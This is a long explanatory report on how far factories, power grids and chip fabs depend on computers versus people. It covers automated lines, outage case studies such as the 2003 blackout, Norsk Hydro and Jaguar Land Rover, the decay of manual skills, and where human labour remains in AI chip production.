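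Journalists who toured the factory later reported many more people. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, reports about 220 workers on one 310-meter line. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, gives the same number and compares the line with a conventional one. Schmidt visited at Xiaomi's invitation and lists the company as a source, so the comparison may well be Xiaomi's own.

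| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Workers | 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Worker-hours per phone | 1.5 | 0.37 |

The last row is a simple division that assumes all the workers are on duty at once. On that assumption, the new line needs about 22 minutes of labor per phone instead of 90, a cut of roughly three quarters, but the line still has 220 workers.

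According to Huy Duc, workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. Schmidt saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room. Others inspect phones, and technicians respond to alarms from the system. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds supervision and maintenance. None of these accounts breaks down the 220 people by job.

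Xiaomi advertised one phone per second, but SlashGear calculated from the annual output of 10 million that the true average is one every 3.15 seconds. The later figures are also hard to reconcile with that annual output. A line that made 600 phones an hour without stopping would make about 5.3 million a year, so the factory's 11 lines would make 58 million. Either many of the lines are idle much of the time or some of them don't assemble whole phones.

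Air conditioners have fewer tiny parts, and their makers report smaller crews. At the Chinese company Gree, a 480-meter assembly line now needs 20 people, down from more than 70, according to Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). Gree puts its automation rate at 80%. Its rival TCL has an "unmanned" line in Guangzhou that finishes an air conditioner every seven seconds, but the article gives no staff numbers for the rest of the site. The information about both factories comes from the companies themselves, as told to Xinhua, a state news agency.

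### Robots in the rest of industry

Few factories are as automated as these. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots every autumn. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, up 9% in a year and more than double that of seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them (59%), followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

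Robot density is the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2024, the latest year for which the IFR has figures, the world average was 132, or one robot for every 76 workers. Even South Korea, which had the highest density at 1,220, had about eight workers for each robot. Germany had a density of 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307.

China's figure shows how much this measure depends on estimates of the workforce. In IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), China had 567 robots per 10,000 workers and ranked third in the world. The IFR then adopted updated employment data from China's statistics bureau, and the figure for the same year fell to 166, in 22nd place. The number of robots had not changed, but the estimated workforce had more than tripled. A national average is also a poor guide to the most automated plants, because it combines them with thousands of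 workshops that have no robots.

### What humanoid robots do in factories

An ordinary robot arm stays in one place, and engineers arrange the equipment around it so that parts always arrive in the right position. Humanoid robots are supposed to require fewer changes to a factory, because they can move around and handle things in spaces laid out for people. They could therefore do the loading and carrying that workers still do at plants like Xiaomi's.

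The number of humanoid robots is growing from a low base. Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Some manufacturers are planning for large fleets. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), the president of Hexagon Robotics discusses what it would take to get from pilots and demonstrations to 1,000 humanoids at work.

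The factory jobs reported so far for humanoid robots are mostly simple handling. BMW is widening its tests in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Leipzig, Germany, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) shows one robot handling a component in a parts-supply area. In Chinese garment factories, robots from the company Aitu have to separate pieces of fabric. This is hard because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to pick it up, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported in August that people are still faster than the humanoids carmakers use.

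Reliability is harder to judge because companies publish little about it. In November 2026 Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts for a full eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions. Neely (2026) notes in *Automation exception logs (robotics)* that the company declined to say how many parts they sorted. The trial shows that the robots could run for a full shift, but without that number it doesn't show whether they did as much work as a person would.

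Failures were better documented in a trial outside a factory. Neely, drawing on the newsletter Robotics Insider, describes six humanoid robots that the Chinese company AGIBOT put to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. One couldn't stock the shelves, and another couldn't get around a full trash bin and walked out of the store.

Homes are harder still for robots. The American company Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not been in before, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% when they used a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is rapid progress in coping with unfamiliar places, but a factory needs a far higher success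 rate, even though it can make the work easier by keeping everything in its place.

### Why firms stop short of full automation

Some companies have tried to automate nearly everything and regretted it. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, cites as examples Adidas's Speedfactories in the United States and Germany, a Stanley Black & Decker tool factory in Texas, and Tesla, where Elon Musk called excessive automation a mistake.

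Part of the difficulty is that small error rates add up over a long process. Making a phone at Xiaomi takes more than 200 steps. Suppose there are exactly 200, that each succeeds 99% of the time and that the failures are independent. The share of phones that get through without any trouble is then 0.99^200, or 13%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the share rises to 82%. Even then, a line making 600 phones an hour would have about 108 each hour that needed a retry, a repair or a person. (These success rates are only an illustration, since Xiaomi's own are not public.)

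Raising the success rate further costs money, and the last improvements tend to cost the most. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied this for computer vision, the kind of AI that inspection cameras use. An AI model becomes more accurate with more data, more training and a larger size, but each increase helps less than the last. A company should therefore stop improving the model when the next gain would cost more than the wages it saves, and leave the remaining cases to people.

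A hypothetical factory spends $100,000 a year on inspectors and can buy one of three versions of a vision system.

| Share of the work automated | Yearly cost of the system | Remaining wages | Total for one factory | Total per factory if ten share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $9,000 |
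| 100% | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

For a single factory, the 80% version is cheapest, because going to 95% would cost another $20,000 and save only $15,000 in wages. If ten factories share the cost of one system, the 95% version becomes the cheapest. If a hundred share it, full automation would be cheapest, at $1,500 per factory.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks in 263 US occupations, using a survey of workers and other experts to set the required accuracy. They found that a firm acting alone could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the wages paid for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy, and the systems that firms adopt then typically do most of the task. They still expect people to keep a share of many tasks in the long run, because the last step to full automation remains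 disproportionately expensive.

The study's numbers apply to recognizing things in images, not to moving objects. It did not measure the other costs of a robot arm, such as grippers, safety fences and the engineer's time to set it up for each product. The general argument probably still applies, because with Yaskawa's screws and Xiaomi's 200 steps, the last fraction of a percent is also valuable and hard to get. It is weaker as a forecast, because the balance depends on current prices, and a robot program that thousands of factories could share would change it just as a shared vision system would.

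## What happens when the computers fail

Companies occasionally lose their computers but keep their staff, which is one half of Cotra's removal test. None of the six events below removed every computer. Most hit alarm screens, office networks or the links between sites, and left many of the controllers on the machines working. The events therefore understate how much output depends on computers as a whole, but they are better evidence about manual fallback, the ability of staff to keep a plant or process running by hand when its computers are unavailable.

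### Silence in an Ohio control room

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and didn't suspect the software for more than 90 minutes. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched trees and went out of service. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* explains that the operators took no action because they didn't know the lines were out.

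The trouble spread to eight states and Canada, and 50 million people lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable.

FirstEnergy's operators could have manually disconnected part of the Cleveland area, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators found this could have prevented the wider collapse. But the operators did not know they needed to act. NERC blames them for not noticing that the alarms had stopped, which is a demanding standard, because a failed alarm system looks much the same on a screen as a working one with nothing to report. The software was one of several causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists operator error, poor line maintenance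 and a lack of reactive power in FirstEnergy's region.

### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers.

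At one of the companies, 30 substations were off for three hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts the longest outages at six hours. The companies stopped using their compromised systems and switched to manual operation. Staff had to restore the substations on site, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. They could do this because a breaker is either open or closed, and once someone closes it, the power flows again without further adjustment.

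*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training institute SANS and the American power industry's security center, E-ISAC, rates the outage as small on a national scale. It says the power companies were attractive targets because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers at many substations remotely. The automation made the attack possible, but the outage was short because people could still run the networks without it, though with difficulty. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under restrictions.

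### What kept running in Poland

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attack as purely destructive and compares it to arson. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity because their local equipment didn't need outside instructions.

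The substations that connect such farms to the grid normally have no staff. If a grid company had needed a farm to change its output that day, someone would probably have had to drive there. The attackers also had enough access to threaten generation, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even without all 30 farms. Those analyses cover only one day and 30 farms, so they give little evidence of how an attack would affect a grid that gets most of its power from sites like these.

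The attackers also tried to erase the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt, and the heat stayed on. They got further at a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. At about 7:00 a.m. its controllers stopped, which also stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system. This attack became public only in August 2026, with CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

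Staff began repairs at about 7:30. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. According to CERT Polska, the intruder who had stopped the plant was still in the network when the repairs began and stayed until about 10:10.

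The staff there needed to know how to restore the computers, and nobody had to run a turbine by hand. They could restore the computers because somebody had kept copies of the programs.

### Aluminum without order forms

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees, lost the use of its office computers on 19 March 2019. Criminals had infected them with ransomware, which scrambles files so that the attackers can demand payment to unscramble them. An employee in Hungary noticed after two hours and took the company's whole network offline. The company refused to pay.

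The attack on Norsk Hydro did not directly affect the systems that control the machines, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). Two days later, the company reported normal production at its power stations, bauxite mines and alumina refineries (Norsk Hydro, 2019). Its smelters also kept up their output, with more manual work. But the division that presses hot aluminum through shaped dies to make products such as window frames and car parts was running at only about 50% of capacity.

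Unlike a smelter, which makes much the same metal every day, a pressing plant makes whatever its customers have ordered. BusinessLIVE (2019) reported that Hydro's most urgent problem was finding the orders and the recipes for filling them. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and workers normally used software to find out which one to take off the shelf. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how staff at the 1,180-person plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, telephoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to private email accounts. The manager took old computers out of storage and bought nearly all the printers and paper at a local store. Salespeople, who no longer had the tools to sell, put on safety gear and carried the printed orders to the presses.

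At Magnor in Norway, pensioners who lived nearby came back to help print and sort orders. The plant had also lost the software for its production line. An employee at a similar plant in Denmark sent a copy on a flash drive, and the staff electrician worked out how to install it, although it was in Danish.

Manual work went on for weeks, and full recovery took several months. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* puts the cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, and BloombergQuint at more than $60 million. The fallback worked, but it took a lot of extra labor, much of it from people willing to work overtime and weekends or do somebody else's job.

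### Car plants without parts or networks

Toyota's system for processing parts orders failed in August 2023 without being attacked. During maintenance on 27 August, staff were deleting and reorganizing data on its servers when the disk ran out of space and the system stopped. Toyota later explained that the backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way.

Some plants stopped with the first shift on 29 August, and by the evening 28 lines at all 14 of Toyota's Japanese assembly plants were down. Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'* cites a Reuters estimate that they make about a third of Toyota's cars. The robots and conveyors still worked, but Toyota is known for keeping few parts in stock and ordering them as needed, so a plant that can't order parts soon has nothing to assemble. Engineers moved the data to a larger server on 29 August,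 and production resumed the next day. Toyota doesn't mention trying to order parts by hand, which may not have been worthwhile for such a short stoppage, given the number of parts in a car.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, had a much longer stoppage. JLR (2025) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down all its systems worldwide after discovering an attack. *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss* (Lidhoo and Thakkar, 2025) reports that the shutdown left the company's highly automated production lines unable to run. JLR built no cars at its main British plants for about five weeks, until a phased restart began on 8 October. It is still not settled who was responsible. A criminal group took credit, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russians were behind the attack.

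The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of such events, put the damage to the British economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It counted more than 5,000 affected organizations. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones, and some of these cut pay or laid off staff. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan. British car production fell by almost 30% in September, according to City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover*.

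The £1.9 billion estimate comes from a model in which JLR recovers at a constant rate until early January 2026. That assumption was too pessimistic, because JLR reported normal production in November, according to Transport Topics' *Cyberattack Drives Major Loss at Jaguar Land Rover*. The model counts £108 million for each week without production. At that rate, finishing the recovery by mid-November would reduce JLR's own share of the loss by roughly £400 million. Sales took longer to recover than production. JLR (2026) reported that deliveries to dealers in the last three months of 2025 were 43.3% lower than a year earlier, partly because new cars took time to reach dealers and partly because the company was phasing out its old Jaguar models anyway.

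### Six failures compared

| Event | What failed | Manual fallback | Time to recover | People affected or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Alarm software at one utility | Available, but operators didn't know they needed it | Up to four days in the US, longer in parts of Ontario | 50 million people |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control systems of three power companies | Yes, switching at substations | Up to six hours; restrictions for at least two months | About 225,000 customers |
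| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Office network and order records | Good in smelting, partial in pressing | Weeks of manual work, months to full recovery | About 800 million kroner |
| Toyota, 2023 | Parts ordering | None reported | One to two days | 14 plants |
| JLR, 2025 | All company systems, shut down on purpose | None reported | Five weeks to restart, about ten to normal output | About £1.9 billion (estimate) |
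| Poland, 2025 | Remote control of 30 farms; controllers at a heat plant | Farms ran on unattended; heat plant staff reloaded programs | Short at the heat plant | No customers lost heat or power |

People recovered fastest when the missing work consisted of a few definite actions, such as closing a breaker or reloading a program. They had more trouble replacing computers that made thousands of small decisions a day about which part goes where. None of those decisions is difficult, but there are too many to make on paper at the normal speed.

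In the removal test, M is the share of output lost without the machines. It was about 50% in Hydro's pressing division after two days, and 100% at JLR's British plants for five weeks. Even the JLR loss doesn't amount to parity, which Cotra defines as the point at which losing the machines hurts more than losing the people, because a car plant without people would also build nothing.

Hydro and JLR both shut down their own networks to contain the attacks. JLR's managers could do that quickly, but they couldn't build cars until the systems came back. Anyone who wanted to switch off an AI system they relied on would face the same difficulty.

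### Why manual fallback decays

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people tend to be badly prepared when automation fails. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are likely to be the hard ones. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

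Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happened. So engineers add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. She raised that problem twenty years before FirstEnergy's operators sat at screens that showed no alarms.

To take over, an operator needs to know how the process responds, which people learn by adjusting it every day and gradually forget if they only watch it. Yet the computer hands over control when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill then than in ordinary running. The operator also needs time to work out the plant's state. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, while operators in Spain in 2025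 had 27 seconds.

The loss of manual skills can stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand. Their successors lack that experience. Hydro could draw on its pensioners' knowledge, but such knowledge disappears as people age. Someone who was 40 when a plant gave up paper orders in 1995 was 64 at the time of the attack and would be 71 now.

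Bainbridge proposed that operators keep in practice, either by taking hands-on control for a short time in every shift or by training regularly in a simulator. She also recognized that simulators are limited, because nobody can program in a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, so she concluded that those systems may need the most spending on training.

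Her paper is mostly argument, and the best recent measurements of skill loss come from outside power plants and factories. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even those who seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, which included keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If the same is true in control rooms, plant staff might still be able to turn the valves but be slow to work out which one to turn.

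Doctors may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths in the bowel. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

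Practice can't help where the equipment has no manual mode. Nobody can do the switching inside a solar farm's inverter by hand, and JLR's workers couldn't run its lines without the network. Staffing matters too. Ukrainian crews could restore substations because there were enough people to reach them. A company that runs unstaffed sites from one control room may have cut those jobs to save money.

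Jeffries and colleagues therefore recommend that staff practice running a plant after losing control of it and after losing sight of its readings, using instructions they can read offline. They think manual operation and paper documents did much to limit the damage at Hydro. The case of the heat plant in Poland suggests that staff should also practice rebuilding the computers from clean copies, which Bainbridge had less reason to consider in 1983.

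### The failures that computers prevent

A list of computer failures leaves out what the computers did right. Governors and control loops correct small disturbances all day, and nobody reports on the blackouts they prevent. Even the 2003 blackout can count in the computers' favor, because on an ordinary day the alarm software would have told FirstEnergy's operators about the three lines. In Poland, software stopped an attack that could have cut off heat to many people in midwinter.

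Some of the evidence is more direct. Failed screw fastenings fell at Yaskawa's robot factory, and reliable electronic controls let British boilers run without full-time attendants. A fair test for a whole industry would compare every stoppage and accident over many years at similar plants with different levels of automation. That would be difficult because plants that automate usually buy newer equipment and change their procedures at the same time.

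Rough arithmetic also supports the objection. JLR lost production of close to 5,000 cars a week during its stoppage, or about 25,000 in five weeks, which is around a tenth of a year's output at that rate. If computers let JLR build even a fifth more cars than it otherwise could, it still built more that year than it would have without them, despite what the Cyber Monitoring Centre considers the most costly cyber event in British history.

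The objection is probably right about the average, but it is weaker for rare large failures, because computers can fail in many places at once. A clerk who forgot to order parts might have stopped one plant, whereas a full disk stopped 14 and disabled the backup too. Hydro's attackers reached 160 sites. Computers can prevent hundreds of small stoppages and still make a very large one more likely, and manual fallback mainly protects against the large one.

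A company may also give up that protection because it expects to save too little from it. At £108 million a week, a five-week stoppage costs JLR £540 million. If we assume that such a stoppage happens once in 50 years and that manual methods could save half the output, keeping those methods ready would be worth about £5 million a year to JLR. At a company of that size, this would not pay for many people to stay in practice at work they almost never do. The estimate leaves out the losses of suppliers, who have no say in whether JLR keeps a fallback.

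## Where people work in the making of AI chips

People could not take over by hand from the machines in a chip factory, which print features thousands of times thinner than a hair. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. Many other companies help make AI accelerators, which are chips built for the enormous number of multiplications in an AI model. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs).

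### Designing the chip

Engineers first decide how many arithmetic units the chip should have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They describe the circuits in code, which software translates into standard cells, small ready-made circuits of a few transistors each. Software also places the cells and routes the wires. Engineers have to verify that the circuits do what the specification requires. Then they send the design for manufacture, a step called tape-out. A mistake they find only in the finished chip can delay them by months.

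An early use of AI in chip design was layout. In 2021 Google published a method, later named AlphaChip, that places a chip's large blocks one at a time. The program learns from many attempts, which score higher for shorter wires and less crowding. Google used it for several generations of its own AI chips and reported that it finished in under six hours what took engineers months. Outside researchers disputed how much better it was than other layout software. People still designed the blocks that it arranged.

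Nvidia now uses AI at more stages of chip design. For each new manufacturing process, the company has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. That used to take eight engineers about 10 months, and a single GPU now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. A second system designs arithmetic circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes one of them, a 64-bit adder that takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software.

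William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, nevertheless thinks AI is a long way from designing a chip without people. Verification takes the longest, and Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run experiments on them. Verification is a bottleneck task, a step that limits the whole process however well the other steps go. Saving 80 months of engineers' time on the cells lowers the cost of a chip, but it doesn't get the chip finished sooner if everyone is waiting for verification.

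OpenAI has used its models to help design its own accelerator, Jalapeño, which went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* ("AI begins to optimize its own brain"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the models' changes reduced the cell area of two main types of arithmetic unit by about 13% and 10%. In one multiplier, the models cut the area by about 15% and the calculation time from two clock cycles to one. Tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

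In November 2026 OpenAI described similar work for AMD. Its models rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. 凤凰网 reports that AMD used some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its files for later versions. OpenAI estimates that the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. On blocks of an upcoming AMD CPU, the gains were single-digit percentages.

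The 14% is the best result for a single block, so the gain for the whole GPU is smaller. If a block covers 5% of a chip and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by only 0.7%. Still, another 14% is impressive because AMD's engineers had already optimized these blocks heavily.

Engineers did much of the work on both OpenAI's and AMD's chips. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that the models started from components engineers had already optimized and used a lot of computing power to search for better versions. This saved weeks. OpenAI also credits the expertise of the chip company Broadcom in turning the design into silicon, and says that its own models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". AMD itself checked the changes to its central processor. OpenAI has since tested whether its models can design a complete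 processor core from a written specification, which would include more of the work engineers did on these chips.

### From quartz to a blank wafer

Chips start as silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 mm across. To make them, a wafer company melts very pure silicon in a crucible, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it up while turning it. The silicon freezes onto the seed and forms a single crystal as long as a person is tall. A control loop adjusts the heat and pulling speed to keep the diameter constant. Other machines saw the crystal into wafers and polish them.

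The crucible must be made of exceptionally pure quartz, or it will contaminate the silicon. Much of that quartz comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where people operate and repair the mining and purification equipment. At the wafer plant, workers load the furnaces and replace the crucibles, which wear out quickly. When Hurricane Helene hit Spruce Pine in September 2024, the mines stopped for about two weeks. Chip companies had enough stock to continue, but not enough for a stoppage of a year.

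### Hundreds of steps, layer by layer

A fab builds a chip in layers, and each layer takes a series of steps. ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuit patterns, lists the basic sequence in the *Strategic report* of its 2025 annual report. Machines carry out every step automatically, but each step leaves work for people.

| Step | What the machine does | Typical work for people |
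|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Adds a thin film of material to the wafer | Clean the chamber, where the film also builds up on the walls |
| Coating | Spreads a light-sensitive layer, the photoresist | Supply the chemicals, clear blocked nozzles |
| Lithography | Projects the pattern onto the photoresist | Service the light source and optics |
| Baking and developing | Fixes the pattern in the photoresist | Supply chemicals, calibrate heaters |
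| Etching | Removes material the pattern leaves exposed | Replace parts that the gases wear away |
| Ion implantation | Fires charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behavior | Replace the ion source |
| Photoresist removal | Strips off what is left of the photoresist | Maintain pumps and gas lines |
| Inspection | Measures the pattern and looks for defects | Work out what caused an unfamiliar defect |

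The sequence varies from layer to layer. A finished wafer has gone through hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

Lithography largely determines how small the features can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is

CD = k1 · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lenses or mirrors gather. The factor k1 depends on the optics and the process. With k1 at 0.3, an older machine that uses light of 193 nanometers (nm) and has an NA of 1.35 can print features as small as about 43 nm. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine that uses light of 13.5 nm and has an NA of 0.33 can print features as small as about 12 nm. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. One of its models processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds.

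### How wafers move through a fab

Wafers travel through a modern fab in sealed boxes that usually hold 25. Small vehicles on ceiling rails pick up a box from one machine and lower it onto the next. Carrying it by hand would be slower and would risk contaminating or dropping wafers that took months to process. TSMC has extended these rails to connect separate areas of its fabs and has developed a new carrier for its packaging plants. It is also developing a system to restart automatic transport faster after an earthquake.

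Dispatching software decides where each box of wafers goes next. This is harder than on a car line, because a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine for each new layer, and wafers at other stages need those machines too. When an etching machine becomes free, for example, one waiting box may be late for a customer while another has a coating that will spoil within two hours, and the software has to weigh these against thousands of other boxes. TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025 and has added AI to its dispatching system to calculate schedules faster.

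Software also adjusts the fab's processes. Suppose a deposition chamber adds 1 nm of material per second, so a 50 nm film takes 50 seconds. If a film then measures only 49 nm, the rate has dropped to 0.98 nm per second, and the software sets the next wafer's time to 51 seconds. Lithography machines allow finer corrections. ASML's equipment measures how well each layer lines up with the one below, and its software can correct the exposure for each chip on the wafer.

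Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so TSMC also uses virtual metrology, in which a model estimates the result from the machine's sensor readings. Its other AI systems look for failing equipment, inspect wafers for defects and analyze yield, the share of chips that work.

### Why people are still in the fab

In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that most routine work in fabs was already automatic and that people were there largely because machines need fixing. He said he didn't know the industry well, but his guess fits how these systems work. In the deposition example, software can lengthen the deposition time from 50 seconds to 51 without human help. If the rate falls to 0.8 nm per second, the same arithmetic gives 62.5 seconds, but a drop that large probably means something is broken, so a well-designed system stops the machine and calls a technician.

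A technician may have to open a machine's chamber, replace a worn part, clean the chamber, close it and run test wafers before production can resume. Much of this maintenance is planned because parts wear at known rates. A process engineer decides how often to do it and which settings to use, and has to work both out again for each new generation of chips.

Yield problems are less predictable. If chips near the edge of a wafer start to fail, the cause could be any of hundreds of steps, or two machines that each meet their specifications but don't work well together. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers, form a theory and test it. TSMC says generative AI speeds up this analysis.

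The fab keeps starting new wafers while engineers search for a fault. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal defects up to a month and a half before the electrical tests at the end of the line. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day would start about 45,000 more in that time, and all of them could have the same fault.

People also have to install the machines. A lithography machine arrives in pieces, and specialists assemble it, align it and adjust it until its results match those of the machines around it. This work is growing because TSMC is building or expanding fabs in Taiwan, the United States, Japan and Germany. The company is introducing more robots and giving staff wearable devices so that colleagues elsewhere can help with a job. Samsung wants to run fabs without people.

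### Engineers from the toolmakers

TSMC's technicians cannot do all the maintenance, because the companies that make the machines know them best. ASML sends engineers to customers' fabs to service and upgrade its machines. ASML's CFO, Roger Dassen, says its sales of services and upgrades rose in 2025 mainly because customers had more machines (*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*).

These engineers now use AI to diagnose machines, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. ASML still expects to need more of these engineers. In early 2026 it announced a net cut of about 1,700 jobs, mainly leadership roles in its technology and IT departments. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that manufacturing and customer support would keep growing.

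Even the company that built a machine can lose know-how about it. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 machines, introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use, and ASML wants to support them until at least 2035. But some electronic parts are obsolete, and the engineers who know the machines well are retiring. ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own technology. Some of what those engineers know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. This example doesn't show whether AI systems could relearn that knowledge without people.

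Governments have tried to use chipmakers' dependence on service engineers as leverage. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

The fabs kept running, and a year later Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But ASML's other employees could still service many machines, and Chinese technicians could do part of the work themselves, so the episode doesn't show how long a fab could run with no outside service. It does suggest that losing some of the service engineers harms a fab slowly, through worn parts and postponed upgrades, while losing its computers would stop it at once.

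Later rules have focused on the machines. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for more measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025, and the European Union added some advanced lithography machines to its own list that November. ASML's machines already needed a Dutch license, so the European rule changed little for the company.

### From a finished wafer to a server

An AI accelerator needs a lot of fast memory close to its processor. Companies such as SK Hynix in South Korea make this high-bandwidth memory by grinding memory chips very thin, stacking them and connecting them through tiny vertical wires. Machines do the grinding, stacking and bonding. One bad chip can ruin a whole stack, so much of the engineers' work is testing chips before stacking and finding out why stacks fail.

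Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, machines mount several processor chips and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC is extending its fabs' transport and process control systems to its advanced packaging plants. People do the same kinds of jobs there as in the fab, including maintenance, process engineering and finding faults.

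Automatic testers run electrical checks on each finished package. Engineers write the test programs and decide what to do with chips that only partly work. A company can often sell these chips with the faulty sections turned off. OpenAI was still qualifying the Jalapeño chip for production in August 2026, although it already worked.

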